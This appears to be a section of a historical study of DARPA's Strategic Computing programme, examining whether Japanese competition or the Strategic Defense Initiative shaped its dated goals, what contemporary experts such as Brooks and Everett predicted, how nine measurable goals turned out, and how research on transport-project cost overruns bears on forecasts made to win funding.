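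If DARPA had chosen its dates to compete with Japan, it would presumably also have set its final deadline before Japan's. Ten years from MITI's announcement was 1991, but DARPA scheduled its most advanced speech and language systems for 1992 and 1993. DARPA may have thought its goals were harder, or expected Japan to be late, but there is no sign that it worked backwards from a Japanese date.

Two hardware goals in the spring draft are the most likely examples of direct Japanese influence. The first was for logic machines, a type of computer central to the Japanese project but not to American AI research, and had targets in 1986 and 1990. The second was for dataflow computers, which start each step of a calculation as soon as its inputs are ready. Kahn observed that Americans had developed dataflow computing without exploiting it and that the Japanese had taken it up. He promised a simulation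 of a dataflow machine with 100 processors by 1986.

Kahn probably included these two technologies at least partly because Japan had chosen them. He also gave 1986 targets to other kinds of computer, so Japan's influence on the choice of technologies does not show that it determined their dates. It also does not explain the milestones for vision, speech and language, which had no dates until the October plan. Japan may have contributed indirectly, because a rival with a published timetable makes an agency without one look unprepared, but that argument does not appear in any of the surviving drafts.

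### The first two budgets

Reagan signed the appropriation for fiscal year 1984 on 8 December 1983. It included $50 million for Strategic Computing, a small sum by DARPA's standards. *Physics Today* reported that the agency had requested $867 million for the year, 18 per cent more than the year before. Strategic Computing's $50 million equalled about 6 per cent of that request but more than a third of the increase.

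For fiscal year 1985 DARPA asked for $95 million, the figure in the October plan. Cooper defended the request before the House Armed Services Committee, whose staff had pressed him about Japan a year earlier. Ron Newman's post to an early internet discussion group, *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (1984), reproduces a trade newspaper's report of the testimony. Cooper promised computers with up to 10,000 times the capability of existing ones, and said that the future military balance "could well depend" on using "superintelligent computers" to control weapons. Pentagon officials told Congress to expect "wars by computer" and said the side with better technology would win them.

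The newspaper's report of Cooper's testimony does not mention Japan. Newman, who worked at Xerox, noticed that this left the argument without a convincing opponent. He wrote that everyone knew how backward Soviet computing was, and asked whom the Pentagon expected to fight in a war of computers. Cooper may have talked about Japan in parts of his testimony that the newspaper left out. But the programme now had its first year's money, and he was making a military case for the second year's.

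## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the plan

By early 1984, when Cooper was asking Congress for a second year's money, many observers suspected that Strategic Computing was really part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. SDI grew out of President Reagan's announcement on 23 March 1983 that the United States would step up its work on defences against ballistic missiles. It would need very fast and reliable computers, and Cooper was involved in both programmes. If DARPA wrote the October plan to serve SDI, the president's missile defence policy might explain the plan's promises better than the agency's wish for a larger computing budget.

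### The order of events

| Date | Strategic Computing | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1981 | Kahn suggests a large computing programme to Cooper | |
| September 1982 | Kahn's first draft | |
| 23 March 1983 | | Reagan's speech |
| 1 April 1983 | Date on the earliest known draft with "Strategic Computing" in its title | |
| Mid-April 1983 | First announcement to Congress | |
| 28 October 1983 | The October plan | |
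| 8 December 1983 | Reagan signs the first appropriation | |
| 25 April 1984 | | Cooper defends SDI before a Senate committee |
| 1984 | DARPA gives up its gallium arsenide work | SDI takes it over |

Kahn wrote his first draft six months before the speech, and Cooper traced the idea of a large programme back to the autumn of 1981. In *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993), Cooper said that Congress had refused DARPA's requests for more basic research money in two successive budgets. He therefore decided to create a large, highly visible programme aimed at military problems and put the new money in the budget for applied research. DARPA could then spend part of it on basic research and, he said, "no one will see it". Cooper wanted the programme to have specific objectives and timetables, which the researchers disliked.

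If Cooper remembered this correctly, he had a reason to want specific goals well over a year before Reagan's speech. He was recalling a decision made twelve years earlier, but the division of the money roughly fits his account. He had imagined diverting $30 million or $40 million from a programme of $100 million, and universities received 43 per cent of what DARPA spent in the first year, though some of their work was applied. Cooper did not mention missile defence as a motive for the programme, but Norberg did not ask him about it, so the omission is weak evidence that it was not one.

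Cooper told Roland and Shiman that he had named both initiatives while taking part in discussions after the speech. The draft dated 1 April already had "Strategic Computing" in its title, so he either renamed Kahn's proposal within nine days of the speech or had chosen the name beforehand. The missile defence programme had its name by 8 March 1984, the date of Agnew's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Agnew, 1984). SDI's name may even have been modelled on the computing programme's.

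The shared word "strategic" is therefore poor evidence that the two programs shared a purpose, though it was bound to cause confusion. The Pentagon usually uses the word for long-range nuclear forces, and none of DARPA's three applications was part of those forces.

Roland and Shiman also point out that DARPA first announced the computing programme to Congress three weeks after the speech. The timing is weak evidence of a link between the two, because agencies normally discuss their budget requests with Congress in the spring.

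### The case for a connection

Roland and Shiman call the evidence of a link between the programmes "circumstantial but impressive". Part of it is in DARPA's October plan, which discussed the need for machines that could act in unpredictable situations. The plan gave the "projected defense against strategic nuclear missiles" as an extremely demanding example. Such a defence would have to react so quickly that the military would probably need to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. Few readers in October 1983 would have missed the connection with Reagan's speech.

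But missile defence was only an illustration. DARPA did not make it one of the three applications, so it did not give it a time line. A missile defence system would also have had little use for the AI programs those applications required, such as programs that could recognise a ditch or understand a pilot speaking through an oxygen mask.

DARPA also wanted computers that could survive in "high-radiation environments", which would matter for satellites and for any equipment near a nuclear explosion. Roland and Shiman describe a similar requirement for the navy's battle management system, so this need was not unique to missile defence either. The navy's system would depend on signals processed in space, by chips that would have to run at 200 megahertz and tolerate an absorbed radiation dose of about 10 million rads.

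The emphasis on radiation declined after the speech. By October DARPA had dropped "Survivability" from the title. It planned to build its new computers in silicon first and use radiation-resistant gallium arsenide, which Kahn had emphasised in the spring, "later in the program". If DARPA had been adapting the plan to missile defence, it would more likely have increased the emphasis on radiation.

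The Fletcher report is also part of the evidence. After Reagan's speech, the administration asked a team led by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, to study whether missile defence was feasible. The Defensive Technologies Study Team, as it was formally called, had Agnew as its vice chairman and devoted a full volume of its report to computing. Cooper knew Fletcher well, because Fletcher was running NASA when Cooper went to work at Goddard, so the two may have discussed their plans. The volume is good evidence that SDI needed better computers, but the study came too late to influence Kahn's first draft, and Roland and Shiman do not report that it changed any later one.

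Cooper's testimony to Congress is more direct. According to Roland and Shiman, he linked the two programmes more than once. As DARPA's director he knew what the computing programme was for, but he was also trying to get money for it, and he later admitted using the Japanese threat, which he did not take seriously, for the same purpose. His testimony therefore shows that he was willing to present missile defence as a use for the new computers, but it is less reliable evidence of why DARPA wanted to build them.

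### The gallium arsenide transfer

In 1984 Cooper moved DARPA's gallium arsenide work, a substantial part of Strategic Computing, to SDI. Microelectronics received 29.8 per cent of the programme's spending in fiscal year 1984, or about $14.6 million, more than any other part. Most of that money paid for pilot production lines for gallium arsenide chips. In the spring draft, Kahn had wanted each line to produce 100 wafers a week and had set a 1987 target of chips with 6,000 logic elements and 16,000 bytes of memory.

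SDI had an obvious use for chips that could withstand radiation in space. Cooper told Congress that their transfer to SDI was "one of the most spectacular transitions of technology in DARPA history". If DARPA had developed the chips for SDI all along, the transfer would have been the natural next step, and he would have had less reason to call it spectacular.

Cooper also gave the work to SDI to free DARPA's future budgets from an expensive commitment, a joint venture with the aerospace company Rockwell International to build a large pilot line. Roland and Shiman report that he later regretted the decision, which suggests he thought the technology mattered for more than missile defence.

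Cooper's interview with Norberg supports this. He said that DARPA had begun investing in gallium arsenide before his time, and that he wanted to move it out of the laboratory and into military electronics generally. He chose Rockwell because it already supplied the armed forces and was likely to propose the new chips for its own systems. DARPA also paid Raytheon to develop gallium arsenide modules for radars. Cooper gave this as an example of how he tried to put mature research to use, and did not connect it with SDI.

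The transfer affected the schedule because DARPA's plan for naval battle management depended on gallium arsenide chips in space, and another office now controlled their development. The programme also received only $62.9 million in fiscal year 1985, its second year, compared with the $95 million DARPA had requested in the October plan. The loss of the gallium arsenide work may account for some of the difference.

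### Separate budgets and private doubts

Cooper and DeLauer privately opposed SDI, according to Roland and Shiman. They did not believe it would work and feared it would take money from better programmes. The White House sensed similar opposition across the Pentagon and gave SDI its own office to protect it from a hostile bureaucracy. Cooper and DeLauer cooperated by transferring projects to the new office. Cooper later said that SDI's technologies were "not going to be successful in my lifetime" and that he had "dumped" as many of them as he could.

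Cooper said this in 1994, when it was easy to be sceptical about Star Wars, and he had publicly defended the programme at the time. But his earlier career makes his private doubts believable. In the 1960s he had worked on missile defence research for DARPA, studying how radar could distinguish a falling warhead from a decoy. In the early 1970s he coordinated the Pentagon's work on laser weapons, which some people hoped could shoot down missiles. He told Norberg that there had been "probably too much optimism" about them, and the armed services later cut their spending when the weapons did not materialise.

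The two initiatives were also funded differently. SDI began mostly as a collection of existing projects. Officials found that agencies were already spending $1.6 billion on missile defence research, and the administration added $400 million to bring the total to $2 billion, which it considered large enough to match Reagan's rhetoric. Strategic Computing was funded entirely with new money, but its first-year budget was only an eighth of the $400 million added to SDI.

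The administration probably did not hide part of SDI's cost inside Strategic Computing, though some critics suspected it did. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the computing programme over five years, so it could have concealed only a small part of a $2 billion effort. The one large transfer that Roland and Shiman describe moved work from Strategic Computing to SDI. DARPA had also funded missile defence openly since the 1960s and had no need to disguise it as research on computer vision.

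### Cooper, Tsongas and Biden

On 25 April 1984 Cooper and other officials defended SDI before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Two Democratic senators, Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware, questioned Cooper about how the system would decide to fire. The administration hoped to attack Soviet missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning, a phase that lasts only a few minutes. The senators asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to use its weapons in space, and whether anyone could realistically reach the president in time for an informed choice.

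Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. Roland and Shiman report that as the senators persisted, he became irritated, called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him of one thing: "I don't want the program in the hands of a man like you."

The question was reasonable, and DARPA had come close to answering it six months earlier in the October plan. DARPA wrote there that a missile defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, which implied that there would be little or no time to consult the president. In the same section, it acknowledged that military commanders worried about what autonomous systems might do as a crisis turned into a war, and that the factors affecting a missile defence decision would be very complex and unpredictable. Cooper could have repeated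 these points and explained what safeguards he had in mind. By refusing to discuss the problem, he made it look as if DARPA had not thought about it.

The hearing was about SDI, but it damaged Strategic Computing's reputation too. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group alarmed by the use of computers in nuclear weapons, concluded that they did not want Cooper in charge of the computing programme either. The belief that the two programmes were closely connected persisted for years. Most computer researchers still supported Strategic Computing, and the concern faded as the two programmes diverged. Roland and Shiman add that the two later converged, though never in the way the critics had feared.

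### How much SDI explains

SDI almost certainly did not cause the plan. Kahn had proposed the main lines of research, at about the same cost, before Reagan gave his speech. The speech may have affected how DARPA revised the proposal, but the changes DARPA made between the spring and October mostly moved it away from missile defence. The two programmes more likely resemble each other because both grew out of Reagan's military build-up, which rewarded officials who could offer advanced technology as an answer to larger Soviet forces.

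The claim that SDI helped to sell the plan has more support. Cooper linked the programmes in testimony, and the passage on missile defence gave supporters of the president's policy another reason to approve the computing money. But the association could lose votes too. The Democratic majority in the House was already sceptical of Reagan's defence increases, and some senators showed strong distrust of SDI at the April 1984 hearing. In the best-documented exchange about the first request, the committee's leading staff member wanted more money because of Japan. Roland and Shiman do not identify any member of Congress who supported Strategic Computing because of missile defence, so it is unclear whether SDI gained the programme more support than it lost.

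No surviving evidence shows that SDI shaped the dates. The milestones for vision, speech and language first appeared after Reagan's speech, so SDI could have influenced them, but those capabilities were of little use for shooting down missiles. A faster signal processor would have been much more useful, and Kahn's spring draft set a target of a trillion operations a second by 1990. He could have added that target after Reagan's speech, but he would have had to act quickly, and he set similar timescales for machines with no particular connection to missile defence.

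When Cooper described the pilot's associate to Norberg, he mentioned a different military project, the F-22, a fighter that the air force was then planning. He and DeLauer had agreed to try to get AI into it. Cooper thought the opportunity would be brief, because engineers would be reluctant to add unfamiliar technology once they had settled the aircraft's design. The fighter's timetable could have given DARPA a practical reason to want early results from the pilot's associate. Cooper did not say that it determined any of the published dates, and it would not explain the dates for the land vehicle or the naval system.

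## Early expert assessments and the results of the dated goals

Several experts assessed the October plan before its first functional objectives fell due in fiscal year 1986, so their doubts were not the product of hindsight. The most thorough assessment came from Joshua Lederberg's Defense Science Board task force, whose meetings in 1983 had already influenced the plan. Its members agreed that the programme was important but disagreed about how long it would take.

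### The Lederberg task force

DeLauer's instructions discouraged the group from questioning DARPA's hardware dates. According to the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), he told the members to assume that compact, powerful supercomputers would be available by the 1990s and to work out what the armed forces could do with them. They therefore left chips and materials to others and concentrated on AI software, which they studied on visits to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Their final report was due in October 1983 but was not finished until December 1984.

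Cooper sponsored the study, and several of its members had ties to the field. Lederberg had worked with Feigenbaum on DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems. Charles Herzfeld, a vice president of the electronics company ITT, had directed ARPA in the 1960s. Bobby Inman ran the joint research company that American computer firms had formed partly to compete with Japan. But none of the members ran a university AI laboratory, so they had less at stake than the specialists who had given Kahn his dates.

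The task force called DARPA "absolutely right" to drive its research with three specific military problems, but warned readers of the plan not to assume that anyone knew exactly how to solve them. Nobody yet knew how to give a vehicle adequate vision, let a pilot talk freely to a computer, or make a program understand a changing battle. Computer scientists could solve only "primitive toy problems" in these areas.

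The members also expected the AI methods to take longest, followed by writing and debugging very large programs, and rejected the idea that faster hardware would set the pace. This work on methods and software was the least certain part of DARPA's schedule.

The task force illustrated the gap between laboratory and battlefield systems by comparing two typical examples. A laboratory demonstration might use 10,000 items of data and 100 rules, and take a day to respond. A system on which lives depended might need 10 million items and 10,000 rules, and have to respond in one second, about 86,000 times faster. The members thought parallel computers might make systems 10,000 or more times faster, but people would still have to supply the rules.

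Until recently, expert systems had cost about $1,000 per rule to build. At that price, the 30,000-rule system in the October plan would have cost $30 million, a fifth of the programme's planned budget for its third year. The task force warned that collecting the rules might cost more than all the other hardware and software combined, because somebody first had to understand the human behaviour the program was supposed to reproduce. It wanted programs that could learn by reading books or questioning experts directly, but those programs would have needed the language understanding DARPA was still trying to develop.

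Lederberg wrote that the members disagreed mainly about timing. He printed their views in signed appendices rather than force a compromise, and each appendix carried a notice that it did not necessarily represent the group. This was candid, but it gave the Pentagon no alternative dates and no estimate of how likely DARPA was to meet its own.

The appendices on two of the applications show how much opinions differed. Herzfeld and two co-authors thought that the AI expected within ten years could produce a vehicle that travelled at up to 60 kilometres an hour and recognised roads, landmarks and moving obstacles. They gave no calculation for the speed, so they may have taken it from DARPA's plan.

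Philip Shutler, a retired Marine general, and William Shields were more cautious about the pilot's associate. They reported a consensus that no existing expert system could combine data from many sensors and make decisions for a pilot in low-level flight, and that the technology would come too late for aircraft whose designs were settled in the 1980s. This conflicted with Cooper's hope of getting AI into the air force's next fighter before engineers fixed its design. Shields's caution is more believable because it went against the interest of his employer, BDM, the contractor at whose offices Conway's team had rewritten the plan. He and Shutler also recorded a concern that DARPA was aiming too far ahead, when the services could already use something as modest as a program for planning aircraft maintenance.

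### Everett and Brooks

The sharpest criticism came from two members of the task force, Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks, in letters to Lederberg, who printed them at the back of the report. Everett was president of MITRE, a non-profit company that designed command systems for the military. Brooks had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and had written a well-known book on why software projects run late. Both supported research on AI and faster computers, and Brooks endorsed the group's report, but they objected to what DARPA expected the research to produce and how soon.

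In March 1984, Everett wrote that he was unconvinced that AI was the answer to all problems, or that a thousandfold increase in computing power would be particularly helpful at the time. He thought the military first needed to understand its problems better. His main example was SAGE, the 1950s air defence system he had helped to design. Every 15 seconds, it went through a full cycle of tracking more than 100 aircraft, guiding interceptors and serving about 60 operators, using fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. DARPA estimated that the expert systems for naval battle management would need at least 100,000 times as many instructions a second.

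The comparison is a little unfair, because SAGE left most of the hard decisions to people. But Everett wanted people to keep making those decisions. He proposed replacing "the least expert and most numerous people first", such as staff who gathered reports and prepared routine orders. He was troubled by DARPA's ambition to imitate and even outperform the most expert people.

Everett also had a test for requests for more computing power. He was willing to believe that a faster computer would help if engineers had already built something useful that could not yet track enough aircraft, but he lost confidence if they said they could do nothing useful with existing equipment. He applied similar reasoning to the autonomous vehicle. A tank had a crew of four, and the army was finding it hard to manage with three. Everett asked how anyone could build a tank with no crew if they could not yet build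 one with a crew of two.

In May, the day before the task force presented its findings to the full board, Brooks wrote that the programme "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". After a year of visits and briefings, he believed AI was much less advanced than he would have gathered from DARPA's plan. The task force had found only two or perhaps three expert systems in real operational use. He thought the time-sharing, networks and workstations that AI research had produced along the way justified all the money spent on it, but he called twenty years of results in AI itself disappointingly meagre.

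He also judged each application separately:

- **Pilot's associate:** a sound idea, if DARPA put a modest version into real aircraft early and improved it with experience.
- **Autonomous land vehicle:** of doubtful value even if it worked. Machine vision was so far short of what it needed that he could see no credible path from one to the other.
- **Battle management:** a poor choice, because DARPA was starting with the commander's decisions instead of the staff's routine work. He found it inconceivable that machines would produce trustworthy battle plans on DARPA's schedule.

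Brooks was too hopeful about the pilot's associate, which never reached an operational aircraft. He and Everett were closer to right about battle management. The navy did get a useful expert system, FRESH, at its Pacific Fleet headquarters, but it helped staff monitor ships' readiness and find replacements for them. DART, the transport-planning program, also took over staff work.

Brooks made his own forecast in another appendix. He argued that the most valuable development for defence in the 1990s would be an ordinary single-chip computer, running 10 to 100 million instructions a second, with 2 to 16 megabytes of memory. He expected it by the early 1990s because the commercial market was already moving that way. Intel's 486 chip, released in 1989, ran at about 20 million instructions a second, so his forecast came true. The October plan called for DARPA to buy 25 to 40 specialised LISP machines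 a year at first, but by the end of the 1980s ordinary workstations were displacing them. Brooks had chosen a much easier target, since he was extending a trend that many companies were already investing in.

The two men had interests too. MITRE designed the conventional systems that Everett preferred, and Brooks wanted the Pentagon to spend more on microcomputers. Brooks also feared that heavy funding for AI would draw the country's best young computer scientists into problems that were not ready to be solved. This fear was reasonable because the task force counted fewer than ten first-rank university AI programmes, DARPA's estimates implied a need for up to 2,000 professionals, and more money could not train those people within a year or two.

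### Two critiques in the computing press

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the group alarmed by Cooper's Senate testimony, was more concerned about whether AI weapons would be reliable than about when they would arrive. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote its critique, *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*. The group circulated it in 1984, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, published it in February 1985. The three openly opposed handing military decisions to machines, but they knew the technology well, and Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET.

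DARPA argued in the October plan that war was becoming too unpredictable for ordinary computers, and gave the example of a radar in a recent conflict. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that suddenly split up in different directions. The radar pointed at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers needed several days to write a solution at home and fly it to the battlefield. DARPA expected that users could change the rules of an expert system much faster.

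Ornstein, Smith and Suchman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the unpredictability of war. Because an AI program, like any other, may behave wrongly in situations its designers did not anticipate, they argued that the military should not rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic. DARPA had a fair point about how quickly people could correct a program, but somebody has to notice the failure first. A pilot can ignore bad advice from an AI associate, but a missile defence that made its own decisions within minutes would leave no time for correction.

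DARPA could have met every milestone on time and still produced a system that was unsafe to trust, so the later results neither prove nor disprove these critics' argument.

Mark Stefik's *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, in the July 1985 issue of the same journal, is more relevant to the dates. Stefik was an AI researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, had trained in Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, and had written about expert systems with Conway when she worked at Xerox. He had reason to be sympathetic, so his judgement that the programme was overscheduled is notable. The land vehicle alone depended on several uncertain research projects all finishing on time.

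All four critics had worked at the Xerox centre, so they may have influenced one another. Still, Stefik, Brooks and the Lederberg task force came to similar doubts about the schedule from rather different positions. Members of Congress who wanted a second opinion could have found one by the summer of 1985.

### A sample of the results

Many of the goals, such as a program achieving "some understanding" of a question, are too vague to score. The table covers nine goals that included a number and have a reasonably comparable result.

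| Goal | Due | Best comparable result | Did the conditions match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drives on a road at 10 km/h | 1985 | DARPA's vehicle reached 10 km/h in November 1985 | Yes, on an empty paved road |
| Signal processor runs 1 billion operations a second | 1986 | Carnegie Mellon's Warp computer ran about 100 million in 1986 | Roughly |
| Vehicle drives off road at 5 km/h | 1987 | DARPA's vehicle reached about 3 km/h in August 1987 | Roughly, on a short course |
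| Computer with 1,000 processors | 1987, in the spring draft | The Connection Machine had 65,536 very simple ones in 1986, and the commercial nCUBE/10 could hold 1,024 full-sized ones | Yes, for the nCUBE/10 |
| Program recognises sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker | 1988 | Carnegie Mellon's SPHINX got about 96 per cent of words right in 1988, for any speaker | Mostly, with a restricted grammar |
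| Vehicle drives on a road at 80 km/h | 1990 | DARPA's vehicle reached about 20 km/h, but a German van had reached 96 km/h in 1987 | The van used an empty motorway |
| Signal processor runs 1 trillion operations a second | 1990 | The fastest parallel computers ran roughly 10 billion | Roughly |
| Program recognises sentences from 10,000 words, for any speaker | 1992 | Programs handled 20,000 words in 1992, but got more than one in ten wrong | No, people read aloud in quiet rooms |
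| Expert system has 30,000 rules | About 1993 | Digital Equipment's XCON had about 10,000 in 1989 | No, XCON did not have to keep up with a battle |

DARPA clearly met the 1985 road goal and the 1988 speech goal. It far exceeded its goal for the number of processors and came fairly close to its first off-road speed goal. The 1992 speech result is hard to classify, because the vocabulary was twice as large as planned but the conditions were easier. DARPA's own projects missed the other four goals by a wide margin.

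### Speech recognition

Speech had the best record of the AI functions. In 1987 DARPA began comparing its contractors' programs on the same recordings of spoken questions about navy ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. That was close to what the battle management system would have needed. The 1988 goal allowed a program to adapt to each speaker, but SPHINX, which Kai-Fu Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon, did not need to.

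SPHINX relied heavily on limits on which words could follow others. When Lee removed them, its accuracy fell to about 71 per cent. The 1992 goal was therefore much harder, since it called for natural grammar as well as ten times as many words. DARPA ran its public tests in quiet surroundings, so they provide no score for the two goals that involved a noisy cockpit.

The method that worked differed somewhat from the one in DARPA's October plan, which emphasised giving programs explicit knowledge of pronunciation and speech sounds. SPHINX used hidden Markov models, a statistical method in which a computer learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. DARPA therefore met its date partly because researchers were free to change their approach, which supports Kahn's view of how to run a research programme. Cooper could reply that the dated goal gave the researchers a target.

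Shared benchmarks may also have helped. The Defense Science Board had urged DARPA to develop them for speech, vision and translation without waiting for parallel computers, and speech researchers soon had one that showed which methods made fewer errors. The land vehicle had public demonstrations instead, which a contractor could prepare for by making the vehicle work on one particular road.

### The vehicle

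Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, built the van that reached 96 kilometres an hour. It used a small set of ordinary microprocessors. DARPA had estimated that its own vehicle would need thousands of times more computing power to see well enough at 60 kilometres an hour.

He managed with so little because his programs examined only a few small parts of each picture and predicted where the edges of the road would appear next. A motorway has clear markings and gentle curves, so following one was far easier than the task DARPA had described, which included obstacles and open country. But DARPA's goal of 80 kilometres an hour was also for a road, and its vehicle reached only a quarter of that speed. For this goal, Everett was right that a better understanding of the problem could matter more than a thousandfold increase in computing power.

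Driving across open country was much harder. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a DARPA race of about 212 kilometres through the Nevada desert, and the winner averaged about 31 kilometres an hour. They followed a marked route, mostly on dirt tracks, using satellite navigation. The 50-kilometre reconnaissance trip that DARPA had imagined in 1983 was therefore possible in some form, but more than a decade after the programme ended. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so DARPA was right that the technology could be built but wrong about how soon.

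### Computers and expert systems

The signal-processing goals are the clearest test of a hardware forecast, because Kahn had dated them in the spring draft, before Cooper pressed him to date the AI goals. Warp ran at about a tenth of the speed planned for 1986. No computer passed a trillion numerical operations a second until December 1996, about six years late. Kahn's schedule required speeds to grow by a factor of about 5.6 a year in the late 1980s. Between 1990 and 1996, the speed of the fastest computers roughly doubled each year, which was still very rapid progress.

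By contrast, the goal for the number of processors was easy to meet. Each of the Connection Machine's 65,536 processors handled only one bit at a time, so engineers could fit many on a chip. Machines could also have many full-sized processors. The nCUBE/10, a commercial machine introduced in 1985, could hold up to 1,024. DARPA understood the limits of such counts, and wrote in the October plan that finding out whether 100 processors made an application 50 times faster mattered more than knowing a machine's maximum speed. But it set no dated goal for such speedups, perhaps because nobody knew what to promise.

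Ronald Ohlander, a DARPA manager and the task force's secretary, made a similar point with two co-authors in an appendix to the Defense Science Board report. They expected software and application design to determine how quickly parallel computers became useful. They also complained that such machines took so long to develop that they were often obsolete by the time they worked. Ohlander worked in the office running Strategic Computing, so at least some of this caution existed inside DARPA.

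XCON, which checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment's computers, was among the largest expert systems of the 1980s. The company had a strong commercial reason to expand it and spent about a decade doing so, but reached only a third of DARPA's target. Engineers had to change roughly half of its rules every year as products changed, so each new rule made the system more expensive to maintain. The task force had foreseen a somewhat different problem, the cost of acquiring the rules in the first place.

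### Rival explanations for the misses

This small sample does not show that the AI goals did worse than the hardware goals. They should have done worse if the need to sell the programme had distorted the dates, because they were given dates only when Cooper needed a more persuasive plan. Researchers met the 1988 speech goal, which was among the late additions, while engineers badly missed the two signal-processing goals, which were already in the spring draft. The funding process may still have contributed to the errors, since the spring draft was also a request for money, but these results suggest that the rewrite was not the only source.

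Goals tied to applications did not clearly do worse than hardware goals either. DARPA met the first vehicle goal, narrowly missed the second and missed the third by a wide margin. The hardware record was just as uneven, with one easy success and two large misses. The results differ more by how far off the deadlines were. Leaving out the processor count, which was easy to satisfy, DARPA met two of the four goals due by 1988 and came close to another. It did not clearly meet any of the four due in 1990 or later.

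Nine goals are too few to establish any of this firmly. They also overlap, since three concern the same vehicle, and the selection leaves out the many goals that nobody could measure. A different selection might give better or worse results.

Ordinary optimism could have produced the same pattern without any influence from funding, because small errors in an assumed rate of progress add up over the years. Everett and Brooks, who worked outside AI, were more pessimistic than most people in the field. Perhaps they were freer to say so, or perhaps people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. The letters don't show which of these explanations is right.

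Budget cuts explain less of the results than they might seem to. DARPA planned to spend $145 million on the programme in its first two years but spent $112 million, 23 per cent less. Nearly all of the shortfall came in fiscal year 1985, which ended before Congress passed the deficit-reduction law in December 1985, so the law cannot have caused it. DARPA had also transferred its gallium arsenide work to SDI. The law's first automatic cuts, in March 1986, took about 5 per cent from defence programmes.

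Later cuts probably delayed some projects, but speech researchers in the same programme met their 1988 goal, while the trillion-operation computer arrived six years late. A shortfall of a quarter might stretch a five-year project to six or seven years if the work depended mainly on money. It would not explain why machine vision failed in shadows or why large sets of rules were so hard to maintain. The programme eventually cost about $1 billion, not far below what DARPA's estimates implied for ten years, although by the end much of the money was going to high-performance computing.

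The best explanation for the failure of the vehicle and the expert systems is that their methods did not scale. Earlier warnings support this explanation, since Brooks had singled out machine vision in 1984 as too immature for the vehicle, and the task force had identified collecting rules as a likely obstacle. The warnings were not perfect, because the task force also doubted that anyone knew how to make a computer understand free conversation, yet speech recognition then improved quickly. Even so, DARPA had good reason to give some dates wider margins than others, but it gave none of them any margin.

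Funding may still have influenced the timelines. Even if technical problems caused researchers to miss a date, the need for money explains why DARPA published the date without a warning. If DARPA had wanted only to inform Congress, it could have described the 1990 vision goal as much less certain than the 1988 speech goal.

### Who was there when the goals fell due

Cooper and Kahn, the two men most responsible for the dates, left DARPA before any of the functional objectives were due. Roland and Shiman list Cooper's departure in July 1985 and Kahn's in September. The first functional objectives, for vision, speech and language, were set for fiscal year 1986, which began on 1 October 1985. After Cooper, DARPA had six directors, including one acting director, before the programme ended in 1993.

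This is evidence of weak accountability, but Cooper did not time his departure to avoid the milestones. He had agreed to his four-year term before Kahn wrote the first draft.

Some of the people involved in the plan were still at DARPA, or had returned, when its goals fell due. Craig Fields, who had helped draw the original time line, was the agency's director when the 1989 goal for cockpit speech fell due. Duane Adams, Kahn's former deputy, ran its office for software and intelligent systems in September 1992, at the end of the fiscal year in which a program was supposed to recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. Both knew where the dates had come from, but by then they were answering to Congress for different programmes and budgets.

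## Studies of forecasts made to win funding

Nine goals from one programme are too few to separate the effect of seeking money from ordinary optimism. Researchers who study roads, railways and bridges can compare the results of hundreds of finished projects with what promoters told the people who approved them. The best-known of these studies concludes that the promoters probably lied in their forecasts.

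### 258 transport projects

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 projects completed between 1927 and 1998 in 20 countries, together worth about $90 billion. They used the estimates available when the authorities decided to build, and adjusted for inflation.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun |
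|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| **All** | **258** | **28%** |

Cost estimates were too low in 86 per cent of the projects that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors studied. They argued that honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low, and should shrink as forecasters gain experience, but these errors had not shrunk in 70 years. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because a whole profession would surely have noticed by then that it was always too hopeful. Instead, they blamed strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval, and they were willing to call it lying.

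This is an argument by elimination, and it includes no evidence of what the forecasters on those 258 projects privately believed. The direct evidence came from Martin Wachs, an American planning researcher who had interviewed officials, consultants and planners about urban transit schemes. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the estimated costs and raised the passenger forecasts for an elected official who wanted a project started. Wachs had only a small number of cases and called most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conceded in the body of their article that they had not finally proved lying to be the main cause, though they were much less cautious in the abstract.

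They suggested that roads did better than railways because of how each is funded. Most American highway money goes to the states by formula, while rail projects often have to compete for approval, so rail promoters have more reason to make a project look cheap. This was speculation, and the cost of railways may simply be harder to estimate. DARPA had something like both kinds of funding, since IPTO's existing budget was renewed every year, while Cooper had to win new money for Strategic Computing. If the suggestion is right, the dates in the October plan should be more optimistic than those in IPTO's routine contracts from the same years.

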